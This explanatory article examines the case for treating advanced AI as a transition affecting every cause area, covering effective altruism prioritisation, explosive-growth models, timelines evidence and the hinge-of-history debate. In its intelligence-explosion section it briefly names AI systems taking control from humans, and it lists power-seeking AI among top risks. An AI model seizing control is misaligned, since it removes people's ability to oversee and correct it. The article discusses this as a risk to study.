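# Advanced AI as a Transition That Affects Every Cause

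## What does it mean to call AI a transition rather than one cause among many?

The transition view holds that the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should shape plans in every field that tries to improve the world, including work on poverty, disease, animal welfare, pandemics and democracy. An older and still common approach treats AI as one problem among many. The "AI transition" is the period in which society moves from today's AI to a world that AI has changed at least as much as farming or industry did.

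Most of the debate has taken place within effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. EA has its own method for choosing between problems, and the dispute about AI is partly about how to use that method.

### How effective altruists compare problems

A cause area is one of the broad problems that donors and workers choose among, such as global health or animal welfare. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, defines a cause more practically in *Cause Selection*, as the field around a problem in which a funder needs expertise and contacts to give money well. The organization looks for specialist staff for each cause it takes up, so adding a cause affects its hiring and budgets.

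To decide what goes on the list, EA funders use three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little attention and money it gets from others. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours uses the same test but says "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the three into quantities that multiply:

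good done per extra worker = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra worker)

The middle terms cancel by design, which lets people replace one quantity they can't estimate with three that they can estimate roughly. Suppose a disease destroys 10 million years of healthy life each year, 1,000 people work on it full time, and doubling their number would solve 1% of the problem. Doubling the workforce would save 100,000 healthy years annually. One extra worker is a thousandth of a doubling, so they would save about 100. If only 100 people worked on the disease and the other figures stayed the same, one extra worker would save about 1,000.

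Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of vaccination. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large organisations have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved.

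By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends more than 1,000 times as much on global health (about $300 billion a year) as on tackling factory farming (under $100 million). The method also has known weaknesses. A narrow problem such as malaria will usually score higher than a broad one such as global health, so whoever defines the problems can influence the result. *Against neglectedness* accepts the general form of the test but argues that 80,000 Hours puts too much weight on how few people already work on a problem. No formula settles how much an animal, or a person born in 500 years, should count.

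### Terms for advanced AI

In Open Philanthropy's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more checkable definition. AI would qualify if it could, without human help, do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drove such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages. Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons or other AI technology would qualify too if they drove the transition directly.

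AI does not need a humanlike mind to cause a transition of this kind. A system that was excellent at forming and testing scientific hypotheses but poor at everything else might be transformative.

The term refers to a change as large as the one that followed the industrial revolution, though people often take it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To correct this, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than anything the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars produced.

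Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what it can do, which is nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Writers disagree on which people to compare it with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores systems from 0 to 100% on the kinds of mental tests psychologists give to humans. Others require it to match an expert at lower cost. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. AGI would very probably be transformative, but AI that isn't general could be too.

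An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend, whoever they are and whether or not their intentions are good. An AI could be perfectly aligned with a dictator, or with a public that doesn't much care how chickens live.

That is one reason people worry about lock-in, a state in which values, laws or power relations become very hard to change for a very long time. *What is lock-in* surveys definitions of the term, including one by the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, in which a single ideology or value system takes control of a region or the whole world and persists for an extremely long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds the condition that history could easily have gone another way. This condition matters because people can't change an outcome that would have happened regardless of what they did.

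### AI on the list, and AI behind the list

EA first took up AI as one cause on a list. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* describes how the organisation began with global health, moved to factory farming because it was much more neglected, and then to future generations, who can't vote or buy anything. It added AI risk as a threat to those generations, and by 2016 was scoring it alongside other causes. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records that year's ranking of ten areas, in which AI risk came first and health in developing countries last, with more than a thousandfold difference in estimated promise between them.

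The list of causes still exists. The version Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted in January runs from power-seeking AI systems and extreme concentration of power, through engineered pandemics, a group of emerging challenges and war between great powers, to factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change. On this view, AI risk is a problem like malaria, with a size, a workforce (fewer than 10,000 people worldwide, by 80,000 Hours' count) and some prospect of progress. A donor can compare the problems and choose one, and a donor who chooses malaria can leave AI to others.

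MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, thinks that treating AI as one cause among many confuses people. He would rather they think of AI as "a certain set of predictions about the world" with implications for most things they care about. Such predictions change the estimates for other causes, so they don't belong on the list as a separate cause.

Factory farming's score for scale, for example, depends on how many animals farms will hold over the coming decades, and its score for solvability depends on what extra campaigning would achieve. Cheap cultivated meat developed with AI would lower the score for scale, while AI that made intensive farms more profitable would raise it. A campaigner who used today's figures for a twenty-year plan would be assuming, probably without noticing, that AI won't change them much.

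AI can be both one cause among many and a transition that affects the others, and 80,000 Hours presents it both ways on the same page. It ranks AI risks at the top of its list, then says that AI might affect every other issue there, so someone who prefers to work on factory farming should still ask whether AGI in five years would make that problem bigger or smaller. A specialist team can handle AI if it is only one item on the list, but if it is also expected to affect every other cause, the people working on malaria have to think about it too.

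### Three claims that come apart

People who call AI a transition tend to run together three claims. Each can be true without the others:

- The conditions claim: AI will change the conditions of work in every field.
- The planning claim: every field should therefore revise its plans.
- The resources claim: AI-related work should get most new money and people.

The transition view itself requires only the claims about conditions and planning. People often make the claim about resources alongside them, and it attracts most of the hostility.

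*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, an early 2025 post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, criticizes the movement for splitting into people who work on AI safety because they expect transformative AI and people who work on other causes as if it were not coming. A footnote concedes that many in the second group do expect it and have other reasons for their choice, such as a lack of suitable jobs. The post asks global health and animal welfare groups whether their projects would hold up if AI reshaped economies and governments over the next 10 to 15 years, and argues that projects that would not are unlikely to be the best use of money. It rejects the conclusion that everyone should therefore work on AI safety. It deliberately assumes only that AI will change the world significantly and fairly soon, without relying on superintelligence.

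A hypothetical example shows how the claims differ. A charity plans to spend ten years, starting in 2027, training primary-school teachers in a low-income country. It argues mainly that children who read and count well earn more as adults, so most of the benefit comes in the late 2030s and after.

The charity's director accepts the conditions claim. Software may soon do much of what a teacher does, and nobody knows which skills employers will pay for in 2040. Commenters on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* cited at least two evaluations of AI tutoring in African countries that had already found very large effects. They also cited an estimate by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge that a programme using adaptive software, apparently without AI, did about eleven times as much good per dollar as cash transfers. Another commenter objected that a tutoring chatbot is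 far from AGI, and that calling both "AI" causes confusion. The post's author agreed that planners shouldn't fixate on current tools, and suggested that they consider a world in which AI teachers soon surpass every human teacher.

So the director accepts the planning claim as well. She breaks the programme into stages of two or three years and plans to decide after each one whether to continue or change course. She moves money from printed textbooks to electricity and devices, and trains teachers to work alongside software. She also puts less weight on wages in 2045 and more on what pupils gain while they are still at school.

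She can do all this and still reject the resources claim. Revising a school programme in the light of AI doesn't require closing it to fund AI research. Closing it would need a further premise, that the next dollar does more good in AI research than in her classrooms. She may doubt that premise because many other donors are already moving into AI, because her staff know schools and not machine learning, or because she wants stronger evidence than AI work can yet offer. One commenter argued that AI tutoring for poor pupils would have to compete with AI tutoring for people who work on high-priority problems, and would probably lose. That argument is about where money should go, so the director can reject it without changing her revised plan.

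People can also accept one of these claims without another in other cases. A donor in 2016 could have given every spare dollar to work on AI risk, purely because of the threat of extinction, and seen no reason for malaria programmes to change how they worked. And someone can accept the conditions claim, check a plan, and find that it still holds up because its benefits come too soon for a forecast about the 2040s to matter much. A supporter of the Shrimp Welfare Project, which speeds up the adoption of electrical stunning before slaughter, estimated in reply to the 2025 post that the project would keep half its cost-effectiveness even if the world were certain to end in ten years.

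### Who holds which claim

The conditions claim has the widest support, extending well beyond EA. In economics, *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes a possible move from an economy in which human intelligence is the scarce factor to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce.

Fewer people accept the planning claim, and some who do are unsure how to act on it. Someone replying to the 2025 post pointed out that a person working in global health can't be expected to forecast the whole economy, and needs someone else to supply a detailed picture first. Coefficient Giving accepts a version of the claim. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was once sceptical that AI work mattered as much as his colleagues thought. He writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation is looking across its portfolios for places to act faster in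 case transformative AI comes soon. It more than tripled its giving for technical AI safety in 2025, from $46 million to $157 million, out of a total of over $1 billion. But it still funds global health, farm animal welfare and housing reform, and tries to spread money so that the last dollar in each area does about equal good. A funder that follows this principle will support the resources claim only as long as AI work offers the better return.

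MacAskill's 2025 proposal would make the transition a major part of EA's mission, but he answers "No!" to the question of whether everyone should focus entirely on it.

80,000 Hours comes closest to accepting all three. Since April 2025 it has concentrated on helping people work on the transition to AGI, and it has stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI. But it applies the resources claim only to a majority of its own readers, because it thinks that returns diminish and that people do better work in jobs that suit them. It also acknowledges that its ranking of problems depends heavily on its assumptions. If it gave up its views about AGI, extinction risk, future generations and long-shot projects, factory farming and global health would rise. If it also stopped giving moral weight to animals, global health might come first. But if it cared only about people alive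 today and still expected transformative AGI as soon as 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. If so, the conditions claim has no subject, and the other two claims, which depend on it, are unsupported. Other critics argue that talk of a coming transformation diverts attention from harms people suffer now. Sceptics within EA mostly dispute the timing. In replies to the 2025 post, they noted that financial markets were not pricing in an imminent transformation and recalled confident predictions of mass famine that had failed. One offered to bet $10,000 against a radical change arriving soon.

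## Why might AI make this the most important century?

An influential case for expecting AI to change conditions in every field comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2021 posts on his blog, Cold Takes. *The "most important century" blog post series* argues that this could be the most important century humanity ever has, because AI could quickly bring about a future that most people place 500 or 10,000 years away. Karnofsky came to the idea from charity evaluation, as a co-founder of GiveWell, and wrote that it was very far from where he had expected to end up.

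His argument has four steps:

1. Economic growth has accelerated over history, and it can't continue at today's rate for very long.
2. AI could automate research.
3. Automated research could make growth explode and lead to technologies such as digital people, which are minds that run as software.
4. The resulting society might lock in its rulers and values for billions of years.

Cold Takes' *AI Timelines* puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

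### Why present growth has to end

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, so this feels normal. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky points out that growth has been this fast for only a couple of hundred years, and was much slower for thousands of years before that. He then asks how long the current rate could last.

An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. Over 8,200 years, which is less time than people have been farming, it would multiply by

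1.02^8200 ≈ 3 × 10^70

Karnofsky estimates that the galaxy contains about 5 × 10^69 atoms. If anything, this is an overcount, because he uses a high estimate of the galaxy's mass and treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom. He also assumes that nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time. Every atom would then have to support five or six economies the size of today's. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner. An economy that doubled every year could keep growing at that rate for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month could do so for about 20 years.

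Some readers objected that economic growth measures value, so it could continue if people kept making better things from the same materials. Karnofsky answers them at length in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. But even if the arithmetic is right, it implies only that growth must slow at some point in the next 8,200 years, and the slowdown could be gradual, lasting several thousand years.

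Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as possible futures. He doubts that stagnation is the most likely outcome because the long-run trend has been towards faster growth. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to the economic record, and the curve reaches infinite output this century. Karnofsky interprets this as growth as fast as physical limits allow. Researchers dispute whether Roodman chose the right kind of curve. Growth has also been roughly steady for the last few hundred years, so an explosion this century would require something to make growth accelerate again.

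### The feedback loop

Karnofsky argues that for most of history, more food allowed more people to live, more people had more ideas, and those ideas produced more food. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output then made people richer without increasing the population.

*The Duplicator* describes a hypothetical machine that makes instant copies of adults. This restores the loop where more output leads to more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. The example starts with 100 people who each produce one unit of goods. Every ten units pay for one new copy, and 100 people have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5% a year. Without copying, output grows by 5% every year. With copying, the second year has 110 people who each make 1.05 units, so output is 115.5. If ideas increase in proportion to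 the population, growth gets faster each year. Output passes 600 in the tenth year and nearly doubles between the fourteenth and the fifteenth.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky describes AI that could do all the human work involved in advancing science and technology, which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). It might be a collection of systems, some of which write papers or design experiments while others check the results. Computers already help with research, but people still do some essential parts of it, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA could make more copies of itself and look for cheaper ways of doing so.

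Economists commonly write the link between researchers and ideas like this:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If S grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. With common estimates for the whole economy (λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4), productivity grows 1.25% a year if the number of researchers grows 4% a year.

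The loop adds a second equation. Suppose AI workers can do every job, each produces output in proportion to A, and their owners spend a fixed share of that output on making more of them. If a fixed share of the AI workers do research, then:

growth rate of S = k × A

where k is another constant. Better technology now makes the AI workforce grow faster, and a larger workforce makes technology improve faster. In this simple version both growth rates keep climbing until energy, materials or something else outside the equations stops them. Ideas that get harder to find delay the explosion but don't prevent it. Most of the work is done by the assumption that AI can do every job.

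### Digital people and lock-in

An explosion in research could produce technologies that change what kinds of people exist as well as how rich people are. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky considers simulated people who are conscious and can do most of what humans do. Anyone could copy them or run them at high speed, and they could live wherever computers can run, including space. Whoever controlled their virtual surroundings could free them from disease and violence, or abuse them almost without limit.

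Digital people could also make lock-in easier. Dictators have always died, and their successors have wanted different things. New generations have replaced old ones, famines and changes of climate have destabilized governments, and no ruler has been able to watch everyone. Digital people needn't age, and the owner of the server they run on could program it to return their society to an earlier state whenever a new party or religion started to win.

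Karnofsky calls the argument for lock-in one of the less developed parts of his series. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he responds to the objection, from the blog Overcoming Bias, that rival societies would still attack each other and so keep the world changing. He suggests that the first developer of PASTA might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries of research, that the great powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or that settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. All three are guesses, and he says he is far from confident.

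He also argues that even if lock-in turned out to be impossible, this century would still be the last chance to influence the handover from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them. The transition view requires even less. People planning a malaria programme need to know whether its working conditions will change in the next twenty years, but not what state the galaxy will be in a billion years from now.

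### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a more quantitative case that doesn't depend on digital people or lock-in. They first ask readers to imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. The first atomic bomb test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

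People and institutions wouldn't speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a normal century in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a recent example of institutional delay, they note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

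Their case for the speed-up compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort grows by about 4% a year. Based on trends in early 2025, they estimate that AI effort grows about 25-fold a year. Better algorithms and bigger training runs were cutting the cost of running a model of given ability about tenfold each year, and the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. As long as AI contributes little to research, this growth hardly affects the total. Once AI matches the human contribution, total effort starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

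They then use the research equation above to calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Progress would have to run at ten times its usual rate, which requires an immediate 21.5-fold increase in effort if λ is 0.75. Effort must then grow by 40% a year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, reaching about 620 times its starting level after ten years. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI doesn't set off a feedback loop in its own software, but AI effort still increases about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. In the model, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

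With a margin this wide, the argument can tolerate large errors in the estimates, but it still depends on the equation having the right form. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version where researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel, so progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Multiplying effort by ten million then speeds up progress about thirteenfold. They concede that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find.

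They expect the speed-up to bring many problems at once, which they call grand challenges. AI systems might take control from humans. Cheaper gene synthesis could make it easier to engineer a pandemic, and factories might build lethal drones so small that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. A dictator with loyal robot soldiers would no longer need human supporters, who can desert him. Governments would have to decide what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space.

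MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that alignment isn't all that matters, because some challenges would arrive before an aligned superintelligence existed to solve them, and some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Many others who expect superintelligence think everything depends on alignment, since an aligned superintelligence would solve the other problems. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, specialists in biosecurity, arms control and constitutional law all have work to do before the transition, and they can't leave it to AI companies.

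### Whether bottlenecks would hold progress back

Economists often object that the tasks AI can't automate would limit growth. Suppose AI does tasks worth 2% of output at no cost, and nothing can replace the other tasks. Even if everyone who did those tasks moves to the remaining ones, output rises by only about 2% (1 ÷ 0.98). On the same assumptions, automating half of all work at most doubles output, and automating 99% multiplies it by at most 100, so the explosive growth in the equations requires automating the last 1% as well.

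Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, applies this reasoning to AI companies. If staff spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, then making coding instant and free would at most double the code they produce. Some of his colleagues disagree with his model.

Karnofsky considered this the weakest point in his series. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he agrees that falling slightly short of full automation could matter a great deal, for example if AI could design experiments but couldn't run them or get permission for them. He replies that AI wouldn't have to automate the whole economy. It might be enough to automate the design and production of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, since these could supply the energy and machines to build more of themselves. He admits he hasn't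 shown how AI would do each of those jobs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments would slow research down, and allow for this by raising the required effort tenfold. They argue that with so much thinking available, AI could design far better experiments, reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and eventually run laboratories with robots. Their allowance assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of laboratories, but extra thinking can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

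They also reply that slow fields don't prevent fast progress on average. A century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and computational biology even if medicine stood still. That supports their claim about the average, but it doesn't show that a particular field, such as malaria research, would speed up. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, does expect a comparable speed-up in medicine. How much any one field changes will depend on how much of its work is thinking and how much is waiting, building or persuading people.

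In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad stresses diminishing returns to research. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. An AI that improves itself may meet the same problem. If the first generation of AI systems builds a second that is twice as capable, the second builds a third that is only 1.5 times as capable as itself, and the gains keep shrinking, progress will soon stall.

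The dispute depends on how much software improves when research effort doubles, which people can try to measure. Gains in software keep accelerating only if each doubling of effort at least doubles performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates from several kinds of software that are mostly above this threshold, and they put the chance of a self-sustaining loop in AI software at roughly even. Their conservative scenario doesn't need the loop, because research effort still grows through more hardware and through algorithms that keep improving at a slower pace. Their equation also already includes diminishing returns, so Thorstad's objection weakens forecasts of a sudden leap in AI ability more than it weakens their forecast of a decade of fast progress.

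Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, raise a different difficulty in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations can change. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals and courts have good reasons to be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean something like electricity or the internet, so they too expect large changes, spread over decades.

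Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that most workplaces will change overnight. It is a weaker reason when an AI company uses its own models for research, because the developer is also the user. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that countries that held back would face strong economic and military pressure from the few that didn't. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor can still accept that AI will change conditions in every field, but would expect more time to revise plans and more chances to see what works.

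### How fast AI is improving

Karnofsky wrote before ChatGPT existed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on trends up to early 2025. Researchers have since gathered more direct evidence of how fast AI is improving. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

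In early 2025 the time horizon was about an hour and was doubling roughly every seven months. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolated that AI would be able to do many month-long tasks within three to six years. METR's figures for 2026 show faster growth, about tenfold a year compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the time horizon would grow from one hour to a working month, about 167 hours, in a little over two years, compared with more than four years if it doubled every seven months. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers a computer can check, which makes them easier than most jobs of the same length.

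The growth models depend on whether AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this question at one company. A small team spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

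The estimate is shaky. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR says the lower figure may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the main conclusion.

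Lewis's more basic objection, in *General capability* (2026), is that nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means an equal gain in AI ability. Degrees on a thermometer, by contrast, are all the same size. A model that goes from one-hour to two-hour tasks may have improved by more or less than one that goes from ten hours to twenty. On this view, "twice as fast" describes a benchmark score and may be a poor guide to how much faster AI will change farming or medicine. The objection applies equally to claims that progress has stalled.

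Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues against settling on any narrow range of dates for advanced AI, whether near or distant, because doing so would mean giving almost no weight to the many equally well-informed people who read the evidence differently.

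## How likely is it that anyone lives at the most important time?

An obvious reason to doubt that this century matters more than all others is that there may be a vast number of centuries, and people in many of them have thought their own was decisive. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", but he barely argued for it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) concluded that the idea was quite unlikely to be true. He has since changed his mind about much of this, but his argument is still the one that anyone who thinks this century is the most important has to answer.

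### Important times and influential times

"Important" is vague, so MacAskill asks how influential a time is instead. He defines this as how much good a unit of resources can be expected to do if spent directly at that time rather than invested. He counts recruiting other altruists as investment.

A time can be important without giving the people alive then much influence. MacAskill's 2019 post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* suggests that the 20th century might have been more important than the 17th, yet one person could have had more effect in the 17th, when there were a fifth as many people. Influence in this sense also depends on knowledge, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it had little influence, despite living at a pivotal time. Influence also varies between people alive at the same time. A farmer in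 the Central African Republic has no access to opportunities to prevent human extinction, however good those opportunities are.

MacAskill chose this definition because it bears on whether to give now or later. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it grows one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, its share of that economy rises sevenfold over the same period. Someone who cares about the next billion years loses almost nothing by waiting two centuries, so they need a special reason to spend today. One possible reason is that the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will later fall. Another is that a technology such as superintelligence will soon let whoever controls it lock in their values.

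### The prior argument

Let H be the claim that ours is the most influential century, and suppose civilization lasts n centuries in all. Before looking at any evidence, MacAskill treats us as equally likely to be in any of them:

P(H | n centuries) = 1/n

This is the self-sampling assumption, on which people should reason as if chance had placed them at random among everyone who ever lives. If there are a million centuries, the prior probability of H is one in a million. Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence E:

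odds after E = odds before E × [P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H)]

The term in brackets, called the Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. The starting odds are 1 to 999,999, so reaching even odds takes a Bayes factor of about a million. MacAskill estimates that a clinical trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about 3. A factor of 100 is conventionally considered decisive, but here it would raise the probability of H from one in a million to only about one in 10,000.

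MacAskill also estimates how large the Bayes factor could be. People at the real hinge would presumably see strong signs of it, so P(E | H) is close to 1. But people at ordinary times see such signs too. In ancient China, the philosopher Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to crush his rivals because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill suggests a 1% chance of seeing such signs at an ordinary time, or one misleading century in the past 10,000 years. He considers that conservative given the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars. If the chance is 1%, the Bayes factor can't exceed 100.

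MacAskill adds that the claim is "fishy" as well as improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, yet we believe what we see when someone deals it. But if the cards come out in perfect order, it's more likely that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude they live at the hinge of history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. In 2019 he put the probability between 0.1% and 1%, and said the range felt made up.

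### Should early centuries count for more?

Toby Ord, a philosopher and another founder of EA, replied in the comments that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior and that MacAskill had chosen the wrong one. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once. If either happens early, it can't happen later, so each should be more likely to happen in an early century than in a late one.

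Ord started from Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose an event has the same unknown chance of happening in every century, and all values of that chance are equally plausible at the outset. After n centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1/(n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives a prior of roughly 1 in 2,000 that the coming century is the most important. Ord prefers a variant that gives half of that. He then measures history in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of history. His prior is therefore 5%, or 2.5% on the variant.

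A Bayes factor of just over 2 raises a 5% prior to 10%, and a factor of 19 raises it to even odds. Raising a one-in-a-million prior to 10% takes a factor of more than 100,000.

MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule goes wrong for a superlative like "most influential". If there will only ever be three people, one of them must be the most influential, so their chances should add up to 1, but the rule gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12, or 3/4. He also objected that the answer depends on when the count begins. The rule gives a chance of around one in three if the count begins with the first computers, about a century ago, but less than one in a million if it begins with the first mammals. A lock-in might also happen when nobody could do anything about it.

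Ord agreed that he wouldn't use the rule for superlatives in general, only where one occurrence rules out later ones. He objected that MacAskill's prior makes extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before anyone has looked at the risks. That objection seems right, and a one-off handover to advanced AI is the kind of event Ord's rule suits. But MacAskill's point about starting dates also holds, so there is little reason to trust the 5% figure. The exchange mainly shows that a one-in-a-million prior isn't required, and MacAskill accepted that earlier generations should get extra weight, though less than Ord gives them.

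Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a separate problem, which concerns averages. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million centuries remain, counting this one. The expected number is about 900,000, and it is tempting to conclude that our chance of being in the most influential of them is one in 900,000. The correct method averages 1/n across the possibilities:

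0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.1

The prior is therefore about 10%, nearly all of it from the case in which nobody comes after us. Counting that case may seem like a technicality, and later versions of MacAskill's argument exclude it by considering only futures in which civilization survives for a very long time. Mogensen objects that this changes the question. Parfit thought our time was decisive because we might not survive it, and anyone certain of a long future would have no reason to work against extinction. The possibility of a short future also matters to donors, because money saved for people who never exist does no good.

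### Can evidence overcome a tiny prior?

Ordinary evidence is often enough to overcome even a very small prior. Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best one to a million, yet after hearing the name, the listener would happily bet at 20 to 1 that it is on his driving licence. Hearing the name therefore multiplied the odds by 20 million, which is the Bayes factor.

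*Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, points out that this works for questions where most sources are honest, such as names and capital cities. Hardly anyone says their name is "Mark Xu" unless it is, so P(E | not H) is tiny. But many people have wrongly called their own age decisive, so evidence can make a large difference here only if ordinary centuries lack it.

Karnofsky looks for evidence of that kind in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a 2021 essay on the burden of proof. He gives a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century, but admits that this looks absurd by simple counting, because with billions of years ahead, the prior for any given century is below one in 10 million. But civilization went from the first farms to computers and space probes in about 10,000 years, and he thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that it will launch a stable, galaxy-wide society in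 the next 10,000. Each of those hundred centuries then has about a one in 1,000 chance of being the most important one for that launch. By his own account, this is still too low to support his estimate by a factor of about 100.

To close the gap, he points to unusual features of the present, including economic growth that can't last and the short history of AI research. *Semi-informative Priors*, an Open Philanthropy report, estimates the chance of AGI using only how long people have worked on AI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that nobody has yet built AGI. A few decades of failure are much weaker evidence against success soon than thousands of years would be, particularly when effort is growing so fast that the coming decades will contain a large share of all the work ever done on AI. The report's best guess, as of 2021, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

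Karnofsky also gives at least a 50% chance that transformative AI would soon lead to a world no longer run by humans, and at least a 50% chance that whatever ran it could then create a stable civilization lasting billions of years. Multiplying the report's 20% by these figures gives 10% for the first outcome and 5% for both. These probabilities are far above one in 1,000, and they use no information about any actual AI system. The two 50% estimates are a better target for criticism than the number of centuries, because they are Karnofsky's judgements and the second relies on the lock-in argument, which he considers underdeveloped.

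MacAskill thought rapid growth was the strongest argument that we live at the most influential time, but that it covers too long a period. It might justify a 10% credence that the most influential 10,000 years include the present. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, that is 0.1% per century, the same as Karnofsky's figure before he considers AI. Narrowing the period to a few decades requires evidence about AI itself.

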